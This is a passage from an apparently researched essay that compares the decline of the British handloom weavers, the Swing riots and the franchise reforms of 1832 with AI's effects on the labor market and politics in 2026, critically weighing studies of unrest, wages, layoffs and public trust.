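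A more basic problem with Davies's evidence is that he chose his main cases because people had revolted. His main cases in 1962 were Dorr's Rebellion in Rhode Island in 1842, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. If a hundred countries go through a boom and a crash and three have revolutions, a study of those three will find a boom and a crash every time, but it will miss the 97 that had no revolution. Davies knew of one case that didn't fit, the United States in the 1930s, where a long rise ended in the Great Depression without a revolution. He gave much of the credit to the government's vigorous response from 1933. He may be right, but then the government's response matters as much as the rise and fall.

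David Snyder and Charles Tilly avoided this selection problem in 1972 by studying every year in France from 1830 to 1960, quiet or violent. They used prices and industrial production to measure hardship, and tested whether violence rose in bad years or when conditions fell behind what people had come to expect. Neither condition predicted violence well. Government repression and national politics, including elections, predicted it better.

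Tilly's explanation was that discontent is widespread most of the time, but people rarely have the means and opportunity to act on it. French peasants, for example, had wanted their old forest rights back for years, and they pressed the claim after the revolution of February 1848, when the threat of repression eased. If so, researchers should look for changes in union strength, soldiers' loyalty and divisions among rulers, and expect little from wage data.

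However, a price index for all of France could not detect the ruin of one trade in one region, and nobody surveyed French workers' expectations in 1830. Snyder and Tilly's result is strong evidence against the idea that hard times in general produce violence, but weaker evidence about what a particular group does after losing a good living.

### Testing the theory on the weavers

If low pay alone drove the weavers to protest, unrest should have grown steadily as their pay fell, whereas sudden losses should have caused it to come in bursts.

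| Period | Weavers' pay | Trade and food | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1808 | Rate for one cloth down 55% since 1802 | Foreign markets closing | Mass strike |
| 1812 | Falling | Economic crisis, food riots | Attacks on power looms |
| 1816–1817 | Some families' earnings halved since 1814 | Postwar slump | March on London |
| 1818 | Still low | Trade improving | Strike for 35% more |
| 1821–1824 | Much lower than in 1808 | Trade good | Little besides petitions |
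| 1826 | One of the largest cuts | General slump | Over 1,100 power looms destroyed |
| 1834–1842 | Near its lowest | Slumps after 1837 | Wage bills, then Chartism |

Sudden losses fit the timing of unrest better than low pay does. A weaver in Bolton earned an average of 20 shillings a week in 1804–1811 and less than 9 in 1818–1825, yet the early 1820s were much quieter than 1808. The protests of 1808, 1812, 1817 and 1826 all came during or soon after a slump or a steep cut in rates.

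Food prices affected protest more over months than over decades. Protest continued even as bread grew cheaper, since the committee's food table implies that a weaver paid about 3.2 pence a pound for flour in 1797–1804 and 2 pence in 1825–1832. But averages over several years hide short spikes, as the food riots of 1812 suggest.

The strike of 1818 fits the rival account better. Weavers struck when trade was improving and a stoppage would cost employers most. They had delegates, a common demand and experienced speakers. In 1826, employers had few orders and could have waited out a strike, and the weavers smashed looms. Bargaining power seems to have influenced how the weavers protested, while hardship had more to do with how desperate they were.

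None of this shows that the earlier boom made things worse, which is the J-curve's distinctive claim. The strike of 1808 fits the theory well, since it came only six years after the peak in that cloth's rate. The rising of 1826 fits less well, because a weaver aged 25 that year had spent an entire working life on falling pay. The recovery of the early 1820s may have raised hopes again, but nearly every slump follows a recovery, so a theory that counts any recovery as the rise would be almost impossible to disprove.

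The boom also drew so many people into weaving that a fall in rates hurt a large share of the population in some districts at once. That could have increased unrest by giving more people a reason to protest, even if none of them compared their pay with what weavers had earned before.

The weavers' history is enough to rule out some simple claims, such as that protest tracks poverty, but not to show what the weavers would have done if their pay had stayed at a laborer's level from 1780 onward. A proper test would compare two similar trades, only one of which had boomed. The closest available comparison is with English farm laborers, who had no boom like the weavers' and whose riots in 1830 were far more widespread than the weavers' rising of 1826.

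### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farm laborers separated grain from its husks by hand with a flail, and this work, called threshing, could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. Farmers bought few machines at first, then many more after 1810. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began to riot, and over the next two years they and others burned farm buildings, demanded money and smashed machines in 45 counties. They often signed their threatening letters to farmers and landowners with the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing."

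Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines helped cause these riots. Nobody at the time had counted the machines, so they searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements of farms that came with one and for manufacturers' lists of customers. They added machines from official surveys of farming, then matched the machines to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

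That comparison could mislead. Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Parishes might also have had both machines and riots for some other reason, such as bad landlords. Caprettini and Voth therefore needed what economists call an instrument, something that changed the number of machines but could affect riots only through the machines.

One study used soil type to estimate how many riots threshing machines caused in English parishes. Early machines were worth buying only for wheat, which was hard to grow on heavy clay. After adjusting for other differences between parishes, a parish that was all clay had on average 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than one with no clay. If clay reduced riots only by discouraging machines, dividing the second figure by the first gives roughly 6.5 riots per machine. Comparing parishes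 without using soil gives less than 0.4.

Caprettini and Voth's method assumes that clay soil affected unrest only through its effect on the use of threshing machines. This can't be proved, but they offer good support for it. Clay soil had no measurable link with unrest before 1830, with spending on poor relief, or with the share of people working in farming.

The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is still too high, because newspapers did not mention most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in a newspaper advertisement. If newspapers advertised one machine in nine everywhere, each machine would account for about 0.7 riots. This correction is rough, but the result is more plausible because the average parish had 0.3 riots in total.

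Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers. In the closer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. They suggest that laborers there had less reason to fight because they could leave for a job in a growing town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, because laborers there had lost the right to keep a cow or a few sheep on it. These comparisons do not use soil to isolate cause and effect, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive. Their policy brief, *Rage against the machines* (2018), also reports a weaker link in parishes that spent more on their poor.

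Threshing machines explain where the Swing riots happened better than when. The machines had been spreading for twenty years before the riots of 1830, which followed a bad harvest, wet weather and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. The riots also spread from village to village along the main roads, as people saw or heard of other riots and joined in. The Swing riots therefore support both Gurr's emphasis on grievance and Tilly's on opportunity.

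The Swing riots of 1830 in England count against the idea that unrest requires a boom first. Farm laborers' conditions had been getting worse for years, through enclosure and the loss of winter work, and a bad season was then enough to set off the riots.

The riots' effect on technology is less certain. Caprettini and Voth wrote in the abstract of their 2017 draft that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in riot areas after the riots, and the 2018 brief repeats the claim. The 2020 journal article and its official abstract leave it out. The result may have been cut for space or some other reason, so the omission does not prove the claim false. But a result missing from the final article is too weak to support a prediction that violent backlash would slow AI for a generation.

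### Why a passing threat can win a lasting reform

Rioters in 1830 were poor, scattered and soon defeated. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, offers a theory of how such people might still change a country's constitution. In their model, a rich minority holds power, and the poor majority can occasionally threaten revolution. The rich can try to prevent one by paying the poor or by giving everyone the vote. Paying costs the rich less, but the poor know that payments may stop when the danger passes. The vote is harder to take back, so it works as a promise of future payments.

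In a hypothetical country with an average income of £100 a year, four fifths of the people are poor and earn £50 each, and the rest earn £300. The highest workable tax is 40%, because above that people would move their wealth into activities the government cannot tax. If everyone pays 40% and the government shares the proceeds equally, a poor person ends up with £70. A revolution would destroy half the country's wealth but let the poor divide the rest, giving them £62.50 each per year. The poor therefore prefer permanent redistribution to revolution, and revolution to being left with £50.

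Now suppose that revolution is possible only in some years, and that people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. In those years, the rulers can offer the full £70. In this example, the poor will accept only if they expect the threat of revolution, and so the payments, to return in more than 58% of years. If the threat returns less often, payments cannot prevent a revolution, but giving the poor the vote can, since a poor majority would then set the tax every year.

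In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a poor population that is always well organized may win welfare payments without winning power, while one that can rebel only rarely may win the vote. They suggest this is why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the strongest socialist party, built a welfare state without giving voters real power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

The example shows a gap in the original proof. If the poor expected to get the vote at the next threat, many of them would settle for payments now, which would give rulers a reason to delay. In the example, this happens whenever the danger returns in more than about 12% of years. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the paper. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, identifies the proposition at issue as the one that sets out when rulers grant the vote. The prediction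 that rulers will grant the vote immediately is safest when threats are very rare.

The historical record is mixed. Lord Grey, the prime minister who brought in the Reform Act of 1832, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Acemoglu and Robinson list two decades of unrest before the act, from the Luddites to the Swing riots. But the act gave the vote mainly to owners and tenants of fairly valuable property, and farm laborers did not get it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extending the vote does not commit the rulers to anything if the poor remain a minority of voters. The act makes more sense as a deal that brought the middle classes over to the rulers' side, which Acemoglu and Robinson allow for by adding a middle class to the model.

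Their figures on inequality also suggest that the 1832 reform brought little redistribution. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has everything, rose in England and Wales from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871. It had fallen to 0.443 by 1901, after the reforms of 1867 and 1884 gave many working men the vote. The growing number of skilled workers also contributed to the fall.

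Large threats have often failed to win reform. The Chartists of 1839 and 1842 probably frightened the government more than the farm laborers had, but Parliament refused even to consider their petitions. Aidt, Leon and colleagues nonetheless find, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, that credible threats have systematically led rulers in Europe and Africa to make democratic reforms. Their article, on the website Democratic Audit, also quotes a reminder that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.

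### Did the Swing riots help to pass the Reform Act?

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) looks for the riots' effect on voters by comparing the general elections before and after them. The Whigs, who favored limited reform, formed a government in November 1830. Their reform bill passed an early vote in the Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and Grey, the prime minister, called an election to get a larger majority. The election, held from April to June 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and a few Radicals won 57% of English seats, up from 43% the year before.

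Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Most constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland, so voters would almost certainly have known about a riot nearby. Each additional riot raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by about 0.47 percentage points, controlling for how it had voted before. Without the riots, the reformers' share would have been about five points lower on average. They describe this as about half of the increase between the two elections, but by their own figures it is closer to two fifths.

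As a check, they repeated the analysis for the 1830 election, which came before nearly all the riots, and for the elections of 1826 and 1835. They found no relationship in any of the three. Riots more than 50 kilometers away also had no clear effect. These results make it unlikely that the riots simply happened in places that already leaned toward reform.

Aidt and Franck also used the time it took to walk to Sevenoaks in Kent, where the first riots occurred, as an instrument for the number of riots nearby. The riots spread along the roads, so places farther from Sevenoaks had fewer of them. This gives a much larger effect, about 2.5 points for each riot. That estimate is probably too high, because the average constituency had nearly ten riots nearby, which would imply a swing of about 24 points, when the actual swing was under 14. Distance from Sevenoaks is also closely tied to latitude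 and longitude, and the instrument becomes weak when they control for both.

Fear may not have been the only reason for the result. A voter who saw a barn burn might have wanted reform out of sympathy for the laborers, or because the old Parliament had failed to keep order. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, an earlier study of the votes in Parliament, Aidt and Franck found that the bill also had some popular support. Although the reformers won the election, the House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and Grey resigned in May 1832. The bill passed in June, after riots in the industrial towns and the king's promise to appoint enough new lords to approve it.

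The riots therefore probably contributed to reform, but the rioters did not gain the vote. The riots frightened landowners and farmers into a reform that strengthened their own position, and Parliament used soldiers and courts against the laborers.

### What happens when workers are no longer needed

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich have no reason to pay the poor or give them a vote if the poor can never threaten them. Workers can threaten a government mainly by striking, or by rioting and hoping that soldiers refuse to fire. If wages collapse late, when AI can do most jobs, strikes would be useless because employers would no longer need the strikers.

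In a small example from the weavers' history, some employers agreed to raise pay in 1818 because they still needed hand-woven cloth. By the late 1830s, factory owners could replace a striking handloom weaver with a power loom, and the weavers got no comparable offer. Workers whose wages rose and then fell would be in the same position. They would have the most bargaining power while wages were rising, when they had the least to complain about, and the least after the fall, when they would be angriest according to the J-curve theory.

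People can riot even when employers no longer need their labor. The laborers of 1830 were losing their winter jobs to machines, and their riots still alarmed voters. Whether a riot threatens a government depends mostly on whether soldiers and police obey orders. If AI also came to do much of the work of policing and soldiering, the risk of disobedience would constrain governments less, though this is conjecture and there is no historical case to test it against.

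Citizens of most rich countries already have the vote, unlike most citizens at the start of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. They assume that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. They concede that coups happen, but argue that excluding voters becomes difficult once political parties exist. If they are right, the vote protects people even after they lose the power to threaten anyone.

How much it protects them depends on how much a government can tax. Suppose that AI cuts a poor person's earnings in the example from £50 to £10 while raising the country's average income to £300. If the government can tax all income at 40% and share the revenue equally, that person ends up with £126, more than before the collapse. If owners can move their wealth abroad and the highest workable tax rate is 10%, the person ends up with £39, less than before.

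Most of the Swing rioters could not vote, so they had to frighten people who could. After a general collapse in wages, most of the people who had lost income would be voters, and they would not need to riot to be heard as long as elections still decided who governed.

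## How the AI labor market of 2026 compares with the weavers' trade

In December 2026 most Americans who wanted a job had one, although an hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier. The clearest losses that researchers link to AI are among call center staff and young people starting office careers. So far employers have mostly responded to AI by hiring fewer people, whereas the weavers' merchants cut the piece rate and kept handing out work.

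### Pay and jobs at the end of 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate still fell slightly, to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labor force, which counts everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The labor force shrank by a million over the year.

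Hourly pay rose by 3% in a year while prices rose by 3.7%. Someone who earned $30 an hour a year ago now earns $30.90 but needs $31.11 to buy the same things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent* reports the same 0.7% fall in real pay for the year to September.

Economists disagreed about the November figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought they were very strong, because nearly everyone who wants work has it and firms are competing for a shrinking supply of workers. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called them "shockingly weak" and said there was little hiring and little firing. The pay data support Long's view. If employers were competing for scarce workers, wage growth should be speeding up, but according to Long it is at its lowest in more than five years.

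AI is only one possible cause of the slow hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* points to high interest rates and inflation, either of which can make employers cautious even without AI.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs and the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas have counted nearly the same number of layoffs that American companies attribute to AI. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports Goldman's count of 208,000 since May 2023, including only 1,200 in October 2026. The Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) gives Challenger's count of 214,218 since 2023. It also reports that Challenger counted 20,992 such cuts in November, more than 16 times October's number.

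Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Cuts attributed to AI rose 160% over the same period, to 142,393. Cuts for all other reasons therefore roughly halved, from about 1.1 million to 550,000.

Some of the shift may be a change in what companies say about their layoffs. A firm that has lost customers can look better to investors by announcing that it is automating. Companies also announce cuts long before they make them. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Wilkins also doubts companies' claims that AI is causing the layoffs because evidence of productivity gains from AI at work is scarce. That objection is weak, since *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews field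 experiments that found gains of 15% to 30%.

Even if AI caused all 214,000 layoffs attributed to it over more than three years, that is about one job in 750. Goldman estimates that data centers have meanwhile created 319,000 construction jobs, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These builders may be the closest 2026 equivalent of the weavers of the 1790s. AI has created a sudden need for people to do the part of the work that machines can't yet do, as cheap yarn once did. The construction boom could also end quickly, once companies have built the data centers they want.

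Goldman expects larger job losses later. It estimates that AI could displace one worker in 11, and its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The weavers' rates also fell most steeply in slumps. If Briggs is right, a calm job market is a poor guide to how many jobs firms could already do without, and the next recession would eliminate more jobs than the last one of the same size.

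### Call centers

Call center staff are the best-documented case of a whole occupation that has started to shrink. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and has deepened since.

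Call center jobs in middle-income countries grew at about the same rate as other office jobs until ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Since then they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump is unlikely to be the cause. Of the call center workers who change jobs, only 10.8% move up to technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

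The decline is small, and other analysts have seen growth. In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is fueling the industry's expansion overseas. Both accounts could be partly right if companies are closing call centers in rich countries faster than they are opening them in poor ones, which would still leave fewer jobs in total.

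### Losses among beginners

In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published the best-known evidence of job losses from AI. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then used monthly payroll records for millions of American workers to compare employment in the most and least exposed occupations. They made the comparison within the same firms so that one company's bad year would not look like an effect of AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall, and pay hardly changed.

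The 13% fall is relative, so if jobs for young people in the least exposed occupations grew by 5%, their jobs in the most exposed ones would have shrunk by about 9%. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports that an August 2026 study from the same Stanford laboratory estimates that young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations is about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

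Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to government records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. By comparing users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also note in their review that demand for beginners fell in the United States but not in Denmark.

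The studies' designs explain some of the gap. If AI reduced demand for all accountants, Danish accountants would suffer whether or not they used it, and comparing users with non-users would miss the loss. The American study would detect it, because it compares whole occupations. But its results would also include the effects of anything else that hurt young workers in those occupations, such as software firms hiring too many of them during the pandemic and then stopping. The Danish survey also covers only the first two years or so of chatbots, when they could do much less than they can now.

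More recent American data support the Stanford finding. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, which found that the share of job postings for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries with widespread AI use, while it was virtually unchanged elsewhere. Most likely, AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some American office jobs, but nobody has yet cleanly separated the size of this effect from that of the end of the pandemic boom.

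People who already have a job exposed to AI are safer until they lose it. Goldman finds that displaced workers aged 35 and older are hurt most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

A drop in hiring can also raise the average wage. Suppose a firm employs ten experienced people at $100,000 and five beginners at $50,000, for an average of about $83,000. If it stops replacing beginners and two of them leave, the average rises to about $88,000, though nobody got a raise. A government watching average pay could mistake this rise for a benefit of automation.

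### Is this the rising part of the path?

In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people in non-physical work is falling. Nobody publishes exactly that share, because the model's physical sector includes surgeons and teachers, whom most statistics class with office workers. The nearest figures are in Irwin and Brown's article, which reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to roughly 32 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The whole economy had about 155 million jobs then, so the white-collar share has fallen from about 21% to 20%.

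Because the share is falling, automation could be lowering wages under the model. But wages still rise if output grows by a larger percentage than the share of workers in physical jobs. If everything outside white-collar work counts as physical, that share has grown from about 79% to 80%, or by a little over 1% of itself. Automation would therefore have raised wages if it added slightly more than 1% to national output in three and a half years. That seems a small amount given the gains in the field experiments, but nobody knows how much of those gains has reached the whole economy.

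The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. White-collar jobs began to fall only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms had automated anything with it. The Burning Glass researchers themselves name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes. The falling share is therefore worth watching, but it is poor evidence that the decline in wages has begun.

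Marinescu also estimates that AI has automated about 14% of non-physical tasks and that wages would start to fall at about 37%. Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* puts the turning point at about a third, but describes slower wage growth there rather than a fall.

If the automated share took three or four years to rise from zero to 14%, it would reach 37% in another five to seven years at the same pace. If it doubled every two years instead, it would get there in less than three years. Both estimates are too uncertain for planning by date. The 14% depends on what counts as automated. A lawyer who corrects a contract drafted by AI has automated some of the task, but two careful researchers could disagree about how much. The model counts a task only when AI does it in production, so an estimate based on what AI is capable of would be too high.

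The 37% is less certain because it comes from the version of the model that Kording and Marinescu set up to show wages rising and then falling. Other reasonable parameter values move the turning point or remove it. That version also holds the quantity of AI fixed. "AI is not growing, but we have a ton of it," Marinescu told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. Companies are adding AI quickly, which could postpone the fall or prevent it.

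Wage data in 2026 show neither a boom nor a collapse. Real pay is slipping, but unemployment is low, and inflation could explain the decline as well as AI could. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the economy is early on the path from rising to collapsing wages, if it is on it at all, and that AI's effect on average pay is still too small to distinguish from other factors.

### Where the two cases differ

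| | Handloom weavers | Work exposed to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One trade, with perhaps one British man in ten | Many occupations, most of them well paid |
| Speed | A week's pay bought 62% less flour after about 28 years | Average real hourly pay down 0.7% in a year |
| Getting in | Little training, and a flood of newcomers | Fewer openings for beginners |
| Getting out | Few factory jobs, and craft unions that kept weavers out | Unemployment at 4.0%, but slow hiring |
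| Tools | A loom that a family could keep at home | Models that a few companies own |
| The vote | Under 10% of British men before 1832 | Nearly all adult citizens in rich countries |

AI could do more harm than the weavers' decline did because it could affect many more trades. Weavers' children could become miners, spinners or clerks, and by the late 1830s wages in most of those trades were rising each year. Goldman's estimate that one worker in 11 would be displaced is close to the weavers' share of British men, so even a forecast that assumes nothing like AGI implies a loss on the weavers' scale. The displaced workers would be spread over many occupations and regions, which would make them harder to organize than the weavers of Bolton or Oldham, but also harder for a government to treat as a local problem.

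The weavers' trade is also a mild guide because its wages fell more slowly than AI could make wages fall. Measured in flour, the weavers' pay fell by about 3.4% a year, five times as fast as American real wages fell in the latest year. In Korinek and Suh's faster simulations, wages collapse within a few years. A weaver's daughter had time to grow up and work in a mill instead. An accountant of 45 whose pay halved in three years would have a mortgage and perhaps no second trade, and if the government took as long as Parliament did to hold an inquiry, it would report after wages had collapsed.

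The British case looks more alarming than the present one because newcomers to weaving pushed the rate down for everybody. A merchant could offer a weaver less for the next piece of cloth without breaking any agreement. Offices today choose whom to hire, and salaries are hard to cut, so the loss falls on applicants while established staff keep their pay.

Freelancers are more exposed to a decline like the weavers'. Many translators charge by the word, work from home with their own equipment and have no common employer to strike against. Demand on online labor markets for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation, has fallen by 20% to 50%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. They also explain that AI could recreate the crowding that hurt the weavers. If it lets people without training do skilled work, more people can compete for the same jobs, and the price of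 the skill falls even while demand for it grows.

The supply of other jobs is the most reassuring difference so far. Weavers who gave up the loom had few other jobs to turn to. American office workers in 2026 face a slow market, but one that still has jobs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the "low-hire, low-fire" pattern to last another year. This difference is reassuring only while AI leaves plenty of work to people. In a late collapse, pay would be falling in the other jobs too, and workers would have even fewer good options than the weavers did.

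Ownership is a less important difference between weavers and today's workers than it might seem. Owning a loom gave weavers no control over the price of cloth, and the loom was worth little once the trade had gone. Workers today rarely own any of the AI that competes with them, except through shares in a pension fund, so they would see little of the gain if income moved from labor to capital. Most weavers did not own cotton mills either, but more is at stake now, because the mills took over one industry's income and AI could take a large part of everybody's.

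The British weavers appealed to a Parliament that did not need their support, so their case is too alarming a guide for rich democracies, where workers can vote. The vote offers much less protection when the companies selling the technology are abroad. A call center worker in Manila can help vote out a Philippine government, but the companies selling the chatbots pay most of their taxes, and answer to regulators, in other countries.

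### Workers who teach the machines

Some companies in India pay workers to be filmed so that robots can learn manual work. In 2025 the Los Angeles Times described one in the southern town of Karur, where employees wearing head-mounted cameras folded hand towels hundreds of times a day. Robot developers need these recordings because the internet has plenty of text but few examples of hands at work. If video can teach robots to fold, pack and stitch cheaply, Kording and Marinescu's more hopeful results, which depend on people keeping the physical work, no longer apply.

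If Allen is right that the weavers' high pay kept the early power loom commercially viable, they also helped to bring in the machine that replaced them. They did so unintentionally and while they were well paid, whereas the filmed workers know what the recordings are for and have had no such boom. The weavers did not supply the loom's design, but a robot trained on video depends on the skill of the people filmed. In principle, this gives those people some bargaining power. In practice, a company that dislikes their price can film somebody else, because one person's towel-folding is much like another's.

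Allen found that low wages kept hand looms in use in Ulster, which suggests that the low-paid workers in India who appear in the videos may not be the first to lose their jobs. A robot that costs the same everywhere saves far more money in a hotel laundry in Chicago than in one in Karur, so their recordings could put Americans out of work first.

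## How fear of losing work to AI affects trust, votes and protest

Fear of losing work to AI spread before many people had lost jobs to it, so researchers have been able to study how the fear affects politics before any collapse in wages. They can also look back at industrial robots, which cut wages and jobs in the American districts that used them most.

### Fear and trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, analyzes a European survey conducted in April and May 2021, before ChatGPT was released, according to Tognetti's *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026). On a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, the average answer was 3.16, as ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports. ScienceBlog calls this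 well above the neutral midpoint of 3, but the average would be the same if 84 of every 100 people had chosen 3 and the other 16 had chosen 4. Europeans were only slightly pessimistic on average in 2021, though those in richer countries were more so.

People who expected AI to destroy jobs were less satisfied with democracy, but the survey can't show which attitude came first. Someone who thinks politicians always fail ordinary people may expect them to fail over AI too. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran experiments on representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read about a future in which AI mostly replaces workers or one in which it mostly creates jobs, so a difference between the groups should come from the text. Those who read about lost jobs reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and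 were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. An earlier version of the paper reported the same result among 400 Americans.

ScienceBlog describes the British effect as "very large." If the term follows a common convention in psychology, the two groups' averages were at least 1.2 standard deviations apart. The typical reader of the job-loss text would then have reported more erosion of trust than about 88% of the people who read the other text. Few real events change trust that much, so the answers probably reflected something besides settled opinion.

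Participants had just imagined a future, and some may have reported how they would feel in it instead of how they felt that day. They answered soon after reading, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. Both groups read a scenario, so some of the difference in trust between them may come from the cheerful text raising it rather than the gloomy one lowering it. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, doubt more generally that how people respond when asked to imagine losing their jobs to AI predicts what they do. They point out that Andrew Yang built a 2020 presidential campaign around that threat and never won a broad following.

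Other researchers have found opinions harder to change. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague told random groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. Granulo thinks such beliefs can change if people are told that democratic choices will shape what AI does to work. The results are compatible, because Menon varied only the date, while Granulo and colleagues varied the outcome. But Menon's result suggests that announcing a wage collapse four years ahead may do little to prepare the public.

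Despite these limits, the survey and the experiments found effects in the same direction, and neither result depended on any actual loss of work. Trust could therefore fall while wages are still rising, and a government might already have less legitimacy when they collapse. How much less is unknown, because rising pay probably supports trust and nobody has measured the two influences together. People who fear losing work to AI also seem more likely to withdraw from politics than to protest. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes them as less active in political discussion and civic life, but did not examine why.

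### People who have used AI

Using AI seems to affect people differently from reading about it. In July 2023, 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts did three office tasks for Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). They improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

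Afterwards the two groups were about equally likely to expect a machine to take their job within five years. Those encouraged to use ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both to themselves and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

Some groups did become more worried about a related risk, losing their job to a person with better technical skills. Among people without a university degree, 6% of those who worked unaided thought this likely, compared with 14% of those encouraged to use ChatGPT. Among graduates, the figures were 11% and 8%. The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense if less educated participants saw for the first time how much a skilled user could do.

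ChatGPT users also gave more support to government training programs and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to gain from AI personally and wanted help for people who would not. They see a possible period in which people likely to gain from AI would vote for programs to compensate those who lose. The shift to the left is less convincing, because the question came right after the ones on social policy and people may have tried to sound consistent.

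The experiment also used ChatGPT from mid-2023, which could do much less than current systems, and half an hour of email and reading is unlike watching an employer give one's work to AI. *What is Work For?* finds that in Denmark, and especially in India, people who use AI at work rate the risk to their own job 0.28 standard deviations higher than others do, though they worry less about society. This comparison can't show that using AI caused the worry, because the people who use it most may hold the jobs it does best.

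### What robots did to voting

The robot studies cover people who had real reason to fear losing work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each extra industrial robot in an American local labor market eliminated about six jobs. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that the places with the most new robots swung furthest toward Donald Trump between the elections of 2012 and 2016. The pattern held after adjustments for trade, offshoring and the kinds of people who lived there.

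Companies in an American town might buy robots because the town was already in decline, and that decline might explain how it voted. Frey and colleagues therefore predicted each area's robot adoption from its old mix of industries and from how quickly other countries were adopting robots in those industries. Local politics in Ohio can't affect how many robots a foreign carmaker buys. The link between robot adoption and votes for Trump remained.

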